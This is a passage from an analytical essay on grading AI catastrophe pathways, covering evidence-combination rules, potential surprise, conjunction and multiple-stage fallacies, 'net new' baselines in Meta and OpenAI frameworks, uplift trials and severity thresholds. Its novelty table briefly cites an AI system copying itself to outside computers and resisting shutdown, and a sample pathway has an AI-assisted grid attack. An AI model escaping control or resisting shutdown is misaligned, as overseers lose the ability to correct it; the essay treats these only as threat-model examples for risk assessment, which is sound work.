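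Combining experts raises a similar problem. Take Lohn's example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The analyst has to decide what they meant by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they meant that no catastrophe will happen, part of their evidence conflicts, and the amount of conflict is

$$0.15 \times 0.80 + 0.85 \times 0.20 = 0.29$$

Dempster's rule throws the conflict away and scales up what is left. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

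| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst treats each expert as only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Two opening figures produce Beliefs that differ by a factor of ten. If the experts had read the same articles, their evidence wouldn't be independent and neither rule would apply. Lohn would then use logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average and would give a Belief of 0.052 in the 30% case. He calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming, and admits that experts who supply triplets are still trying to quantify the unknowable. He also warns that Belief and Plausibility stop being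 simple lower and upper bounds on a probability once the sources conflict.

An analyst who grades in words can skip the arithmetic and still follow Lohn's practical advice, which is to ask not only how probable an outcome is but also how strong the evidence is for it and how strong the evidence is against it. The last question needs real effort because Plausibility in Lohn's sense goes up with ignorance, so a pathway that nobody has examined scores close to 1. An analyst who kept every pathway with high Plausibility would keep the pilots' story until somebody investigated it.

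### Potential surprise

In works published from the 1940s onward, the economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed that people facing a unique decision should measure their disbelief in each outcome, starting from the evidence against it. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, argues that risk analysts should revive the idea. The analyst imagines that an outcome has happened and asks how surprising it would be to someone who still sees the world as they see it today. Zero means that the outcome seems perfectly possible because little or nothing would prevent it, and the top of the scale, say 10, means that it seems impossible.

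Surprise grades don't have to add up to a fixed total, which for Shackle was their main attraction. Suppose a company lists three ways a project might fail, gives them 50%, 30% and 10% of the probability of failure, and leaves 10% for "other", the catch-all that Kaplan and Garrick recommended. Then someone thinks of a fourth way that should get 30%. The catch-all has only 10% to give, so the original figures have to shrink, although nobody has learned anything new about the first three ways. If the company had instead given those three surprise grades of 2, 4 and 7, it could give the fourth a 4 and leave the others unchanged.

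People also tend to give the catch-all too low a probability. In Derbyshire's example, someone estimates their chance of being late tomorrow as lower than the sum of their own estimates for oversleeping, sitting in traffic, stopping to talk to a friend and so on.

The surprise question also makes people look for obstacles. When people ask how likely a cyberattack is, they tend to think about what drives attackers. To say what would make one astonishing, they have to think about what stops attackers. An analyst needs to know these obstacles to grade plausibility.

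Derbyshire acknowledges a weakness of potential surprise, which is that it is entirely subjective. Two analysts can mean different things by a score of 4, and no record of outcomes could show that either was wrong. He suggests that the method might have led the British government to impose a strict quarantine sooner in early 2020, because it directs attention to the worst outcome that still seems possible. He may be right, but this is a judgment made in hindsight about a method that nobody used. He doesn't propose the method as a replacement for existing tools.

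There is better evidence that the choice of word matters. Scenario planners have often preferred "plausible" to "probable" because they expect it to free people from past experience. Ramírez and Selin questioned whether planners should treat the two as rivals in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014). Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues reported a controlled experiment on the wording in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025). Participants worked through part of a scenario exercise about either the coronavirus or the housing market in the UK, and gave the most extreme low and high values they could for outcomes such as the number of deaths. Some had to give values that were "extreme, yet still probable", others values that were "extreme, yet still plausible", and others values that were surprising.

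The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis suggested that participants understood the two words in much the same way. The values for "surprising" were more extreme. The researchers therefore propose that planners ask directly for surprising outcomes, not just plausible ones.

The participants were estimating quantities rather than judging a chain of events, and a more extreme estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Still, an analyst who asks a panel whether a pathway is plausible may well get a rough probability back. It seems safer to ask people for surprising outcomes when they are inventing pathways, and for the evidence against each link when they are grading pathways.

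### Grading a chain link by link

Here is an invented pathway with illustrative grades. Each one assumes that the earlier links have already happened.

| Link | Main evidence against it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A criminal group gets a capable AI model without safeguards | Developers restrict access to their strongest models | High |
| 2. The model finds an unknown flaw in software that many electricity companies use | Companies run different systems | High |
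| 3. The group breaks into several companies' networks | Security staff catch many intrusions | High |
| 4. It gets from office computers to the controls for the power supply | Companies often keep the two apart | Medium |
| 5. It blacks out a whole region | Engineers can isolate the affected parts of a grid | Medium |
| 6. The power stays off for weeks and thousands die | After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's grid, staff restored power within hours, partly by hand | Low |

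The weakest link caps the grade for the whole chain, so this pathway can't score above "low". Someone who disagrees can see which link to challenge. If an engineer showed that attackers could destroy large transformers, which take many months to replace, the last link might rise to "medium" and the cap would rise with it. Analysts should also record how strong their knowledge of each link is. The "low" for the last link relies heavily on one well-known attack, which may have been much less ambitious than the one in the pathway.

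The rule suits ordinal grades because finding the lowest grade requires only that the grades be ordered. It also fits Shackle's view, since someone who would be astonished by one link would be astonished by the whole chain.

But the weakest link only sets a ceiling. Suppose the evidence improved until all six links were "high", and suppose "high" meant a probability of 0.8. Then

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

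Although each step in the pathway is likely to occur, the full sequence probably won't. An analyst who read a "high" plausibility rating for the whole pathway as a probability of 0.8 would overestimate its probability threefold.

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, prove a related result about explanations. They score a pathway by comparing how likely its events become, once somebody makes the root causes happen, with how rare the final event normally is:

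$$\mathcal{E} = 1 - \frac{\log P(\text{every event in the pathway} \mid \text{root causes made to happen})}{\log P(\text{final event})}$$

A score of 1 means the root causes make everything else certain. A negative score means the pathway, even with the root causes in place, is less likely than the final event was to begin with. Haghighat and Janzing show that each event can strongly explain the next while the first event explains the whole pathway poorly.

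In one of their examples, the first of four events has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The second always follows it, the third follows the second once in 1,000 times, and the fourth follows the third once in 100 times. An analyst who treats the first and third events as root causes gets a score of 3/4. If only the first event is treated as a root cause, the same formula gives 3/8. The third event requires separate bad luck, which is easy to miss when a write-up names one starting hazard and presents the rest as its consequences.

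### Why detail makes a story more convincing

People who read a chain like this one tend to make the error that leads from six "highs" to an overconfident verdict. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a description of Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and bright. She had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% picked the feminist bank teller, which cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events,

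$$P(A \text{ and } B) \leq P(A)$$

Professional forecasters did the same with world affairs. At a conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of them for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, so the narrower event seemed more than three times as likely as the broader one.

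Analysts who score pathways need to specify links that critics can dispute, but each added link makes the whole pathway less probable and may well make it more persuasive. One precaution is to write the bare outcome next to the pathway, for example "a cyberattack blacks out a region for weeks", and check that nobody has graded the pathway as more likely than the outcome.

Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages can also help. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about heart attacks in a health survey, about 65% made the error when asked for percentages, compared with about 25% when asked how many of 100 participants were in each group. An analyst could ask how many of 100 criminal groups with such a model would get as far as the controls. For a link with no precedent, the answer would still be a guess, though probably a more consistent one.

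### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying probabilities can also produce an estimate that is too low. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages Of Doom*, published in August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided the race for the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each one, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016), a writer on AI risk, used this case in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* to describe how someone can make almost any event look improbable by listing enough steps towards it.

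He blames three habits. First, people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. For example, a candidate who has survived three rounds is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances in the fourth should be higher. Second, people avoid probabilities close to 1, even for steps that would follow almost automatically. Third, they leave out other routes to the same outcome.

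The blackout pathway shows how much this matters. Keep the 0.8 for the first three links, but suppose that a group able to get that far would be skilled enough to have a 0.95 chance at each of the others. The chain then comes to

$$0.8^3 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.44$$

Now go back to 0.26 and suppose there were three independent routes to the same blackout, each with that probability. The chance that at least one of them works is

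$$1 - (1 - 0.26)^3 \approx 0.6$$

How an analyst divides the story into links also affects the result. An analyst who splits a link of 0.8 into two equal steps should give each step about 0.89. If they give each step 0.8 out of habit, and do the same for all six links, the total for the same story drops from 0.26 to $0.8^{12}$, or about 0.07.

A low product doesn't prove that somebody has committed the fallacy. Events with a probability of 2% do happen, so a single nomination can't show that Silver's figure was wrong. Yudkowsky objects to how people arrive at such figures, so a critic still has to show which of the habits produced the figure.

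A weakest-link grade avoids part of the problem, because splitting a "high" link into two "high" steps doesn't change the grade of the chain. But this also means the grade doesn't protect against the error in the Linda experiment, since an analyst can add any number of "high" links without lowering it. The analyst should therefore state the number of links next to the grade, and ideally list other routes to the same outcome.

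### Storylines in climate science

Climate scientists have shown how to study a pathway carefully without first estimating its probability. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd, Calel and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a physically self-consistent account of how past events unfolded, or of how future events plausibly could. They assign it no prior probability and instead examine what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible.

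Climate models project fairly consistently that the world will warm, but their projections of winds in a given region often differ. If half the models project that a place will get wetter and half project that it will get drier, the average shows little change, which may be an outcome that none of the models projects.

Zappa and Shepherd (2017), in *Storylines of Atmospheric Circulation Change for European Regional Climate Impact Assessment*, dealt with this by choosing two drivers of European winter weather on which models differ: how strongly the upper air over the tropics warms, and how the polar vortex, the ring of winds high above the Arctic, changes. They combined strong and weak versions of each into four storylines and worked out what each storyline would mean for Europe's climate at a given level of global warming. A water company can check whether its reservoirs would cope with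 the driest storyline, and if they would, it hardly needs to know how likely each storyline is.

Shepherd and colleagues also recommend working backwards from a weak point, such as those reservoirs, and using storylines to explore the limits of plausibility so that extreme outcomes are less surprising. Scientists can leave out the prior probability and still calculate how much rain would fall if the drivers behaved in a certain way.

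Analysts of AI pathways can also ask what would follow if an event happened, but they can do only part of the checking that is possible for weather storylines. Scientists can reject a weather storyline that breaks the laws of physics, and they can work out many of its consequences using models tested against past weather. In the blackout pathway, electrical engineers could do something similar for the fifth link by simulating what happens to a grid when an attacker opens certain switches. No comparable model covers the criminal group's choices or the security staff's response, so the analyst must rely on past cases and exercises for those links.

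## Counterfactual novelty and the baseline it depends on

The novelty criterion is meant to identify pathways that have little to do with the technology under study, even if they withstand every objection. An earthquake that bursts a dam is plausible and severe, but it would kill just as many people in a world without AI.

Meta and OpenAI word the criterion almost identically. An outcome is "net new" if nobody can currently bring it about, as described, with existing tools and resources. The description includes the scale of the harm, who causes it and what it costs them, so a familiar disaster can qualify if somebody new becomes able to cause it. A cyberattack that cuts off power to part of a country isn't net new, because attackers did that in Ukraine in 2015, but the same blackout caused by three amateurs with £5,000 probably would be.

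The novelty test is sensitive to wording because an analyst can turn almost any outcome into a net new one by adding details until no past case matches. The analyst can avoid this by asking whether each detail changes how often the harm could happen. A fall in the price of an attack from £5 million to £5,000 puts the attack within reach of far more people, but a fall from £5,000 to £4,900 makes no difference worth recording.

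The test also measures only whether people can cause an outcome, not how often they succeed. Suppose a criminal gang succeeds in one attack out of fifty today and would succeed in one out of ten with an AI model. On a strict reading, the outcome isn't net new because the gang can already cause it. A more generous reading would count it as net new because the gang would need an average of ten attempts per success instead of fifty. Both readings fit the definition, so an analyst has to say which one they are using.

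### Which world to compare with

The two companies differ over what belongs in the baseline, and Meta has changed its answer.

| Framework | Tools in the baseline | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Existing tools and resources | Nothing by name |
| Meta, 2026 | Existing tools and resources | General-purpose AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Existing tools and resources, for example those available as of 2021 | Frontier AI |

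Under the original wording in Meta (2025), an AI model that anyone could download counted as an existing tool. A new model that did no more than the old one would then enable nothing net new, however dangerous both were. In the later wording, Meta asks what people could do without general-purpose AI, which avoids this problem.

Meta's cyberattack scenarios changed in the same way. In 2025 the company asked whether AI could break into a well-protected corporate network for much less than the price of such services on the black market. But that price will fall if criminals start using AI, and each new model would then be compared with a lower price. The 2026 scenarios instead compare the cost and time of an attack with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

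The meaning of "frontier" also changes over time, because it refers to the best models of the moment. A baseline that excludes only frontier AI could include last year's models once better ones replace them. The date in OpenAI's definition helps prevent this, though OpenAI offers 2021 only as an example. A 2021 baseline would still include some AI, since developers could already pay to use the language model GPT-3 and biologists could download AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

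The two baselines therefore give different results for specialised software. Suppose a company released a program in 2025 that only designed proteins. Meta's baseline would include the program because it isn't general-purpose AI, but a 2021 baseline would exclude it because it didn't exist yet. An outcome that needed only this program would count as novel against the 2021 baseline but not against Meta's.

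OpenAI uses different baselines for different risks. For biological and chemical weapons, it asks how much a model helps a novice who already has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. This is reasonable, because the two questions concern different people and different tools, but "new" therefore means different things even within one company's policy.

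Using a fixed date as the baseline has its own problems. Researchers can't go back to 2021 to test what people could do then, and AI isn't the only thing that has changed since. If laboratory equipment became cheaper for unrelated reasons, someone comparing 2021 with today would attribute the resulting difference to AI. The ideal baseline is today's world without AI, but nobody can observe that either.

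### What happens when the baseline moves

The alternative to a fixed baseline is to compare each model with whatever is available when it comes out. Suppose an outcome has a probability of 1% without AI, and ten models appear one after another, each of which makes it 10% more likely than it was before. After the tenth, the probability is

$$0.01 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 0.026$$

An analyst who kept the baseline at 1%, and flagged any model that took the probability at least half as high again, would raise the alarm at the fifth one. An analyst who compared each model only with its predecessor would never flag anything, although the probability would more than double. The small steps add up to the whole rise,

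$$(p_1 - p_0) + (p_2 - p_1) + \dots + (p_{10} - p_9) = p_{10} - p_0$$

but only if somebody adds them up. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual escalation "risk creep".

Companies can produce the same effect by releasing their models at about the same time. If five companies release equally capable models in the same month, each can truthfully report that its own model adds nothing to what the other four provide, even though the five releases together may have doubled the risk.

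The Forum also warns that the fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones carry on. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a company that withholds its own may lose customers without protecting anyone. The Forum does not choose between the two approaches.

An analyst can report both figures, because they are useful for different decisions. A company deciding whether to release one model needs to know what that release would change. A government deciding how much to spend on protection against AI-assisted attacks needs to know what all the models have changed together, which it can't work out from individual reports of "no meaningful increase".

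OpenAI's policy includes a limited version of the moving baseline. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions should prevent a sudden collapse in standards, but perhaps not a gradual decline. Once the other developer's model is out, the overall risk is already higher, so relaxing a safeguard adds less to it. A company can also keep lowering its safeguards while remaining slightly more protective than a competitor whose standards keep falling.

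### A new route, an easier route and an unfamiliar one

Even with an agreed baseline, two people who call a pathway "novel" may mean different things.

| What they mean | What they need to find out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new causal route | Whether these events could have followed one another without the technology | An AI system copies itself to outside computers and resists every attempt to shut it down |
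| An old route made easier, or uplift | How much more often, cheaply or widely people could complete it | Amateurs carry out a cyberattack that used to need experts |
| A route unfamiliar to experts | Whether anyone in the field has described it before | Doctors hear for the first time how an attack on payroll software could close a hospital |

Unfamiliarity depends on what the experts already know, so it fades as they read more widely, and judging it requires no baseline. Shackle's surprise grades come close to measuring it, and horizon scanners often have it in mind when they score novelty. Unfamiliarity and counterfactual novelty can rank pathways in opposite orders. The attack on payroll software is unfamiliar but may have been possible for decades, whereas machines that escape their makers are familiar from generations of novels, although no machine could have done so. A panel asked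 to score "novelty" without further instructions will probably mix the two.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses novelty to distinguish two levels of capability. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could introduce unprecedented pathways. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and also during development for a Critical model.

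In biology, the distinction between High and Critical depends only partly on whether the threat is new. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. But a model also reaches Critical when only the automation is new, if it can be connected to the right equipment and complete without human intervention the whole process for a threat that regulators already list.

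Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, raises the same issue. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, given the right tools and access. Skilled people have found and exploited unknown flaws for decades. Whether Astra opens a new route or makes an old one enormously easier depends on how specifically "route" is defined. The distinction may hardly matter for a safety decision, since a large enough uplift can be as dangerous as something unprecedented. OpenAI's definitions may also change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

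### Why novelty is not part of the risk

Let $p_0$ be the probability of an outcome without the technology, $p_1$ the probability with it, and $s$ the harm if it happens. The expected harm that the technology adds is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \times s$$

The formula has no term for novelty. Compare two routes to a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, with invented probabilities:

| | Old route | New route |
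|---|---|---|
| Probability without the technology | 1% | 0 |
| Probability with the technology | 2% | 0.1% |
| Added expected deaths | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of the route's risk that is due to the technology | 50% | 100% |

The old route adds ten times as much expected harm, but ranking the two by novelty would put the new one first. As the last row shows, this is because a novelty grade behaves roughly like the share $(p_1 - p_0)/p_1$, which epidemiologists call an attributable fraction when they estimate how much of a disease among smokers is due to smoking. This share doesn't reflect the size of the total risk, so a route with a larger share can still add less expected harm.

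Sometimes the technology changes the size of the harm as well as its probability. If $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the harms without and with it, the added expected harm becomes

$$p_1 s_1 - p_0 s_0$$

Suppose an attack has a 1% probability with or without AI, but AI raises the death toll from 10 million to 30 million. AI then adds 200,000 expected deaths without making the attack more likely. The wording about scale in the "net new" definition allows for this case.

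The added harm, which depends on the baseline, is the right figure for decisions about the technology itself, but not for every decision. A government that stockpiles vaccines, for example, protects people from the whole 2% risk on the old route, including the half that has nothing to do with AI. The relevant number for that decision is $p_1 \times s$, or two million expected deaths, which doesn't depend on the baseline.

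### The nuclear chain and the alarm of 1983

The nuclear chain shows that a pathway can fail the novelty test and still be important. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, distrusted the system and doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with so few, so he reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

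The second link of the chain, the false alarm, has therefore already happened without AI, and the chain stopped at the third link, when the operator didn't believe the alarm. A nuclear war caused by a false alarm isn't a new causal route. The same states could start one with the weapons and computers they already have, so on a strict reading the outcome fails the "net new" test.

AI could still change the odds at each link, and not always in the same direction. Suppose that conventional software produces one serious false alarm every ten years, that operators believe 2% of them, and that a believed alarm has a 5% chance of leading to a nuclear exchange. Suppose that AI halves the number of false alarms, but that operators trust it more and believe 10% of the ones that remain. Per year, the probabilities are

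$$p_0 = 0.1 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.0001$$

$$p_1 = 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.00025$$

Although the AI system performs better, it makes the risk two and a half times as high. If the exchange would kill 100 million people, the system adds 15,000 expected deaths a year. It would reduce the risk only if operators believed fewer than 4% of its false alarms. All these figures are invented, but they show that an analyst needs to study how much operators trust the system as well as how often it is wrong.

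The baseline should be the early-warning system that a state would otherwise run during the same years. The 1983 alarm is a precedent, but it shouldn't serve as the baseline because early-warning systems have changed since then. If the state's engineers were about to replace the old software with better conventional software, $p_0$ should account for that replacement.

### The case for the criterion

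If novelty isn't part of the risk, the best reason to screen for it is that armies, police forces, regulators and insurers have built their defences around dangers that have already caused harm. They can't learn how to stop a new kind of harm by studying previous cases, because there are none. OpenAI similarly notes in a footnote that past experience is an important source of information about existing risks, but that a net new risk may need significant safeguards before any harm has occurred.

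There is a practical reason too. The probability $p_1$ of an unprecedented pathway may be too speculative to estimate, but analysts can often find out what existing tools can do, and so may be able to show that nobody could cause the outcome today.

The argument from safeguards has a gap, because a familiar danger can overwhelm existing defences if there is enough of it. A bank's staff may cope with ten break-in attempts a day but fail against ten thousand, even if every attempt uses a known trick. OpenAI recognises this in its High threshold for cybersecurity, which covers models that could increase the volume of existing attacks and upset the balance between attackers and defenders. It is therefore more useful to ask whether present safeguards would hold, since novelty is only one reason they might fail.

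The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave novelty a similarly modest role in *Decision Making Under Great Uncertainty* (1996). He wanted to know which mere possibilities deserve attention, given that nobody can attend to them all. A new bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable series of events, but so might a decision not to build it, and there is no reason to think one more likely than the other. He suggested four signs that a possibility deserves more weight than that:

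- The uncertainty is lopsided. Releasing a foreign species of earthworm has far more unknown consequences than leaving it where it is.
- The action involves something new and untested, since unknown dangers come mainly from there.
- Nothing is known to limit the effects in space or time.
- The action disturbs a complex system, such as the atmosphere, that may never return to its earlier balance.

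Hansson's example of novelty is a fear that powerful particle accelerators might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists dismissed it partly because particles from space have always struck the planet with at least as much energy, so such collisions were not new. An analyst can look for the same kind of natural precedent for an AI pathway, although precedents are harder to find for human behaviour than for colliding particles.

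Under Hansson's list, an action that isn't novel can still deserve attention because its effects have no limits, whereas the Meta and OpenAI criteria exclude any pathway that isn't net new. Hansson's list would probably keep the nuclear chain. The physics of a false alarm is old, but an exchange could spread without any clear limit, and deterrence between nuclear powers is a complex balance that nobody would want to disturb by experiment.

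### Measuring uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers give one group the technology and the other only the baseline tools, then compare the share of each group that completes a task. The difference between the two shares estimates $p_1 - p_0$ for one link of the pathway.

Such trials are slow and expensive, so companies usually start with simpler tests. Meta gives a model basic hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates the cybersecurity risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta tests it on realistic attacks on whole networks. Because these tests have no control group, a high score doesn't show that the model offers anything new. A skilled person with ordinary software might have solved the same puzzles. A low score is still decent evidence that the model won't help much. In 2025 Meta acknowledged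 that the science could not yet give definitive numbers for uplift, and left the final assessment to senior decision-makers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, in which 153 novices carried out a series of tasks in a real laboratory. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. The main measure was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) achieved.

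Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion that AI didn't help. A rough 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts puts the effect of AI between about ten percentage points worse and seven points better, so the trial can't quite rule out that AI doubled the novices' chance of success. Researchers would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

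The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, however, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but a large benefit for complete beginners seems unlikely with the models of mid-2025.

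Developers have released much stronger models since then, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early October, so the 2025 result shouldn't reassure anyone about the newer models. It may also understate what people could achieve with the models in the trial. OpenAI treats any single test of a model as a lower bound on its capability because users keep finding better ways to get results from it.

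The trial's control group searched the internet of 2025, while OpenAI's biological threshold measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. If the internet has become more useful to novices in those four years, partly because people have filled it with AI-written explanations, the trial would show less uplift than a comparison with 2021 would. Researchers can't remove this difference by blocking AI tools in the control group, because participants would still be searching the 2025 internet.

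Finally, AI's effect on one link doesn't show its effect on the whole pathway. If AI makes success at one link 1.4 times as likely and changes nothing else, the probability that a given attempt succeeds from start to finish also becomes 1.4 times as high. But AI might also persuade more people to try. If three times as many did, the expected number of successful attempts would be 4.2 times as high, and most of the increase would come from the additional attempts, which laboratory trials with recruited volunteers can't measure.

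## Severity and irreversibility

A laboratory trial can show how much AI helps a novice make something dangerous, but not how many people would die if the novice used it. That is a question of severity, which the analyst grades as if the whole pathway had already happened. If $X$ is the harm, the grade summarises

$$P(X \geq x \mid \text{every link has occurred})$$

### How likelihood gets into the grade

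Doubts about the links are hard to keep out of the severity grade. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding and would kill 10 million people if it did. An analyst who finds the attack far-fetched may put its severity at 100,000 deaths, which is the expected toll. If someone then multiplies that figure by the 1% again, they get 1,000 deaths, a hundred times too low. In a screen with a gate, the pathway might fail on severity only because the analyst doubted its plausibility.

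A survey question can have the same effect. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The instructions, which the research group MIT FutureTech has published, told experts to divide 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was within five years. The lowest level includes no harm at all. An expert who gave a risk a 90% chance of doing nothing and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe would produce an average severity of

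$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4$$

which is close to "negligible", although the harm would be a 5 if it happened. The question suits a study of expected harm over five years. But an analyst who copied such averages into a severity column, next to a separate plausibility grade, would count likelihood twice.

The analyst also has to decide where the pathway ends. If a vaccine might arrive in time to limit a pandemic, the analyst can add its late arrival as another link or allow for the chance of a timely vaccine when estimating the death toll, but shouldn't do both.

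### Where to draw the line

Published thresholds for the worst grade differ widely. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports two definitions of a global catastrophe, which appear here with those of OpenAI and the MIT study.

| Who set the threshold | Deaths | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("severe harm") | Thousands, including grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
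| Saeri and colleagues ("catastrophic") | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | $10 trillion |
| Global Challenges Foundation | 10% of the world's population, about 800 million today | None given |

Meta gives no figure and asks only for "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects".

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 17.4 million and 100 million people, or 1–5% of the world's population, so it meets every threshold in the table except the last. Two hypothetical attacks meet a different combination of the definitions.

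| Outcome | OpenAI | Saeri and colleagues | Bostrom and Ćirković | Global Challenges Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack kills 5,000 people and costs $20 billion | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A cyberattack costs $150 billion and kills nobody | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The 1918 influenza | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

OpenAI has the lowest threshold for deaths, but its threshold for money is higher than the MIT study's. If deaths and dollars are meant to be equally bad at each threshold, the MIT study's thresholds imply a value of $100,000 per death, and Bostrom and Ćirković's imply $1 million. OpenAI's wording is vaguer, but 2,000 deaths and $200 billion would imply $100 million. Probably nobody intended these values, but they affect which pathways pass, because a low threshold for money includes financial crises that kill few people.

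Comparing deaths with political harm is harder still. The MIT study's scale covers ten types of harm, and experts had to use the highest level reached by any type. "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" is graded the same as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. They also suspect that some experts focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify.

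### Why each step stands for a multiple

A severity scale has to cover everything from a few deaths to the loss of the whole human population. If a five-point scale divided eight billion deaths into equal steps, each step would cover 1.6 billion, and the 1918 pandemic would get the same grade as a car crash. Analysts therefore usually make each step a multiple of the one before, often by ten:

$$x = x_0 \times 10^{g}$$

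Here $x_0$ is the harm at grade 0 and $g$ is the grade. About seven tenfold steps separate a thousand deaths from everyone's death. Steps of this size also suit the imprecise evidence, since even for a past event, the 1918 pandemic, the highest estimate of deaths is nearly six times the lowest.

Real scales are less regular. The MIT study's boundaries for financial loss rise a hundredfold at a time, from $10,000 to $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion. But the top level starts at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no grade. For deaths, "severe" runs from about a hundred to a million, and "catastrophic" covers everything above that. These irregularities matter to anyone who plans to add or average the grades.

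### One grade for many outcomes

Even if every link in a chain occurs, the harm can vary greatly. The nuclear chain might end with one ruined city or with a global famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people if smoke from burning cities dimmed the sun and crops failed. Another team expects less soot and less severe effects. A single grade can't show this range, so the analyst has to choose which case to grade.

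Suppose that a successful biological attack would have these consequences:

| Deaths | Probability, if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 500 | 60% |
| 100,000 | 30% |
| 20 million | 9% |
| 1 billion | 1% |

A typical-case grade uses the middle of the distribution, 500 deaths, which meets none of the thresholds above. For a reasonable-worst-case grade, the analyst excludes the most extreme outcomes, for example the worst 5%, and uses the worst of the rest. That outcome is 20 million deaths, which meets every threshold except the 10% one. A worst-case grade uses the billion deaths, which meets every threshold.

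The typical case is easiest to compare with experience, but it can leave out most of the danger. In this example, the average toll is about 12 million, and the 1% case accounts for more than four-fifths of it. Scoring the worst case can overstate the danger, because an analyst with enough imagination can extend nearly any pathway to human extinction. Nearly all pathways would then get the top grade, and the scale would be no use for ranking them.

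The reasonable worst case is probably the best choice for a screen, as long as the analyst states the cut-off. Like the "worst credible" accident that safety engineers plan for, it has the weakness that people disagree about what is reasonable. If a small chance of something far worse remains, the analyst can write it up as a separate pathway with its own links.

The plausibility grade has to describe the same case as the severity grade. If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack has a 1% chance of killing a billion people, the chance of a billion deaths is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. An analyst who paired the billion deaths with the 5% would overstate the risk of that outcome a hundredfold.

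MIT FutureTech has experts divide 100 points among severity levels, so they can put some points on "substantial" and some on "catastrophic" instead of choosing one. But the published figures are averages, and an average spread over several levels can mean either that each expert was unsure or that confident experts disagreed. An analyst would need the individual answers to tell which.

### Whether anyone can undo the harm

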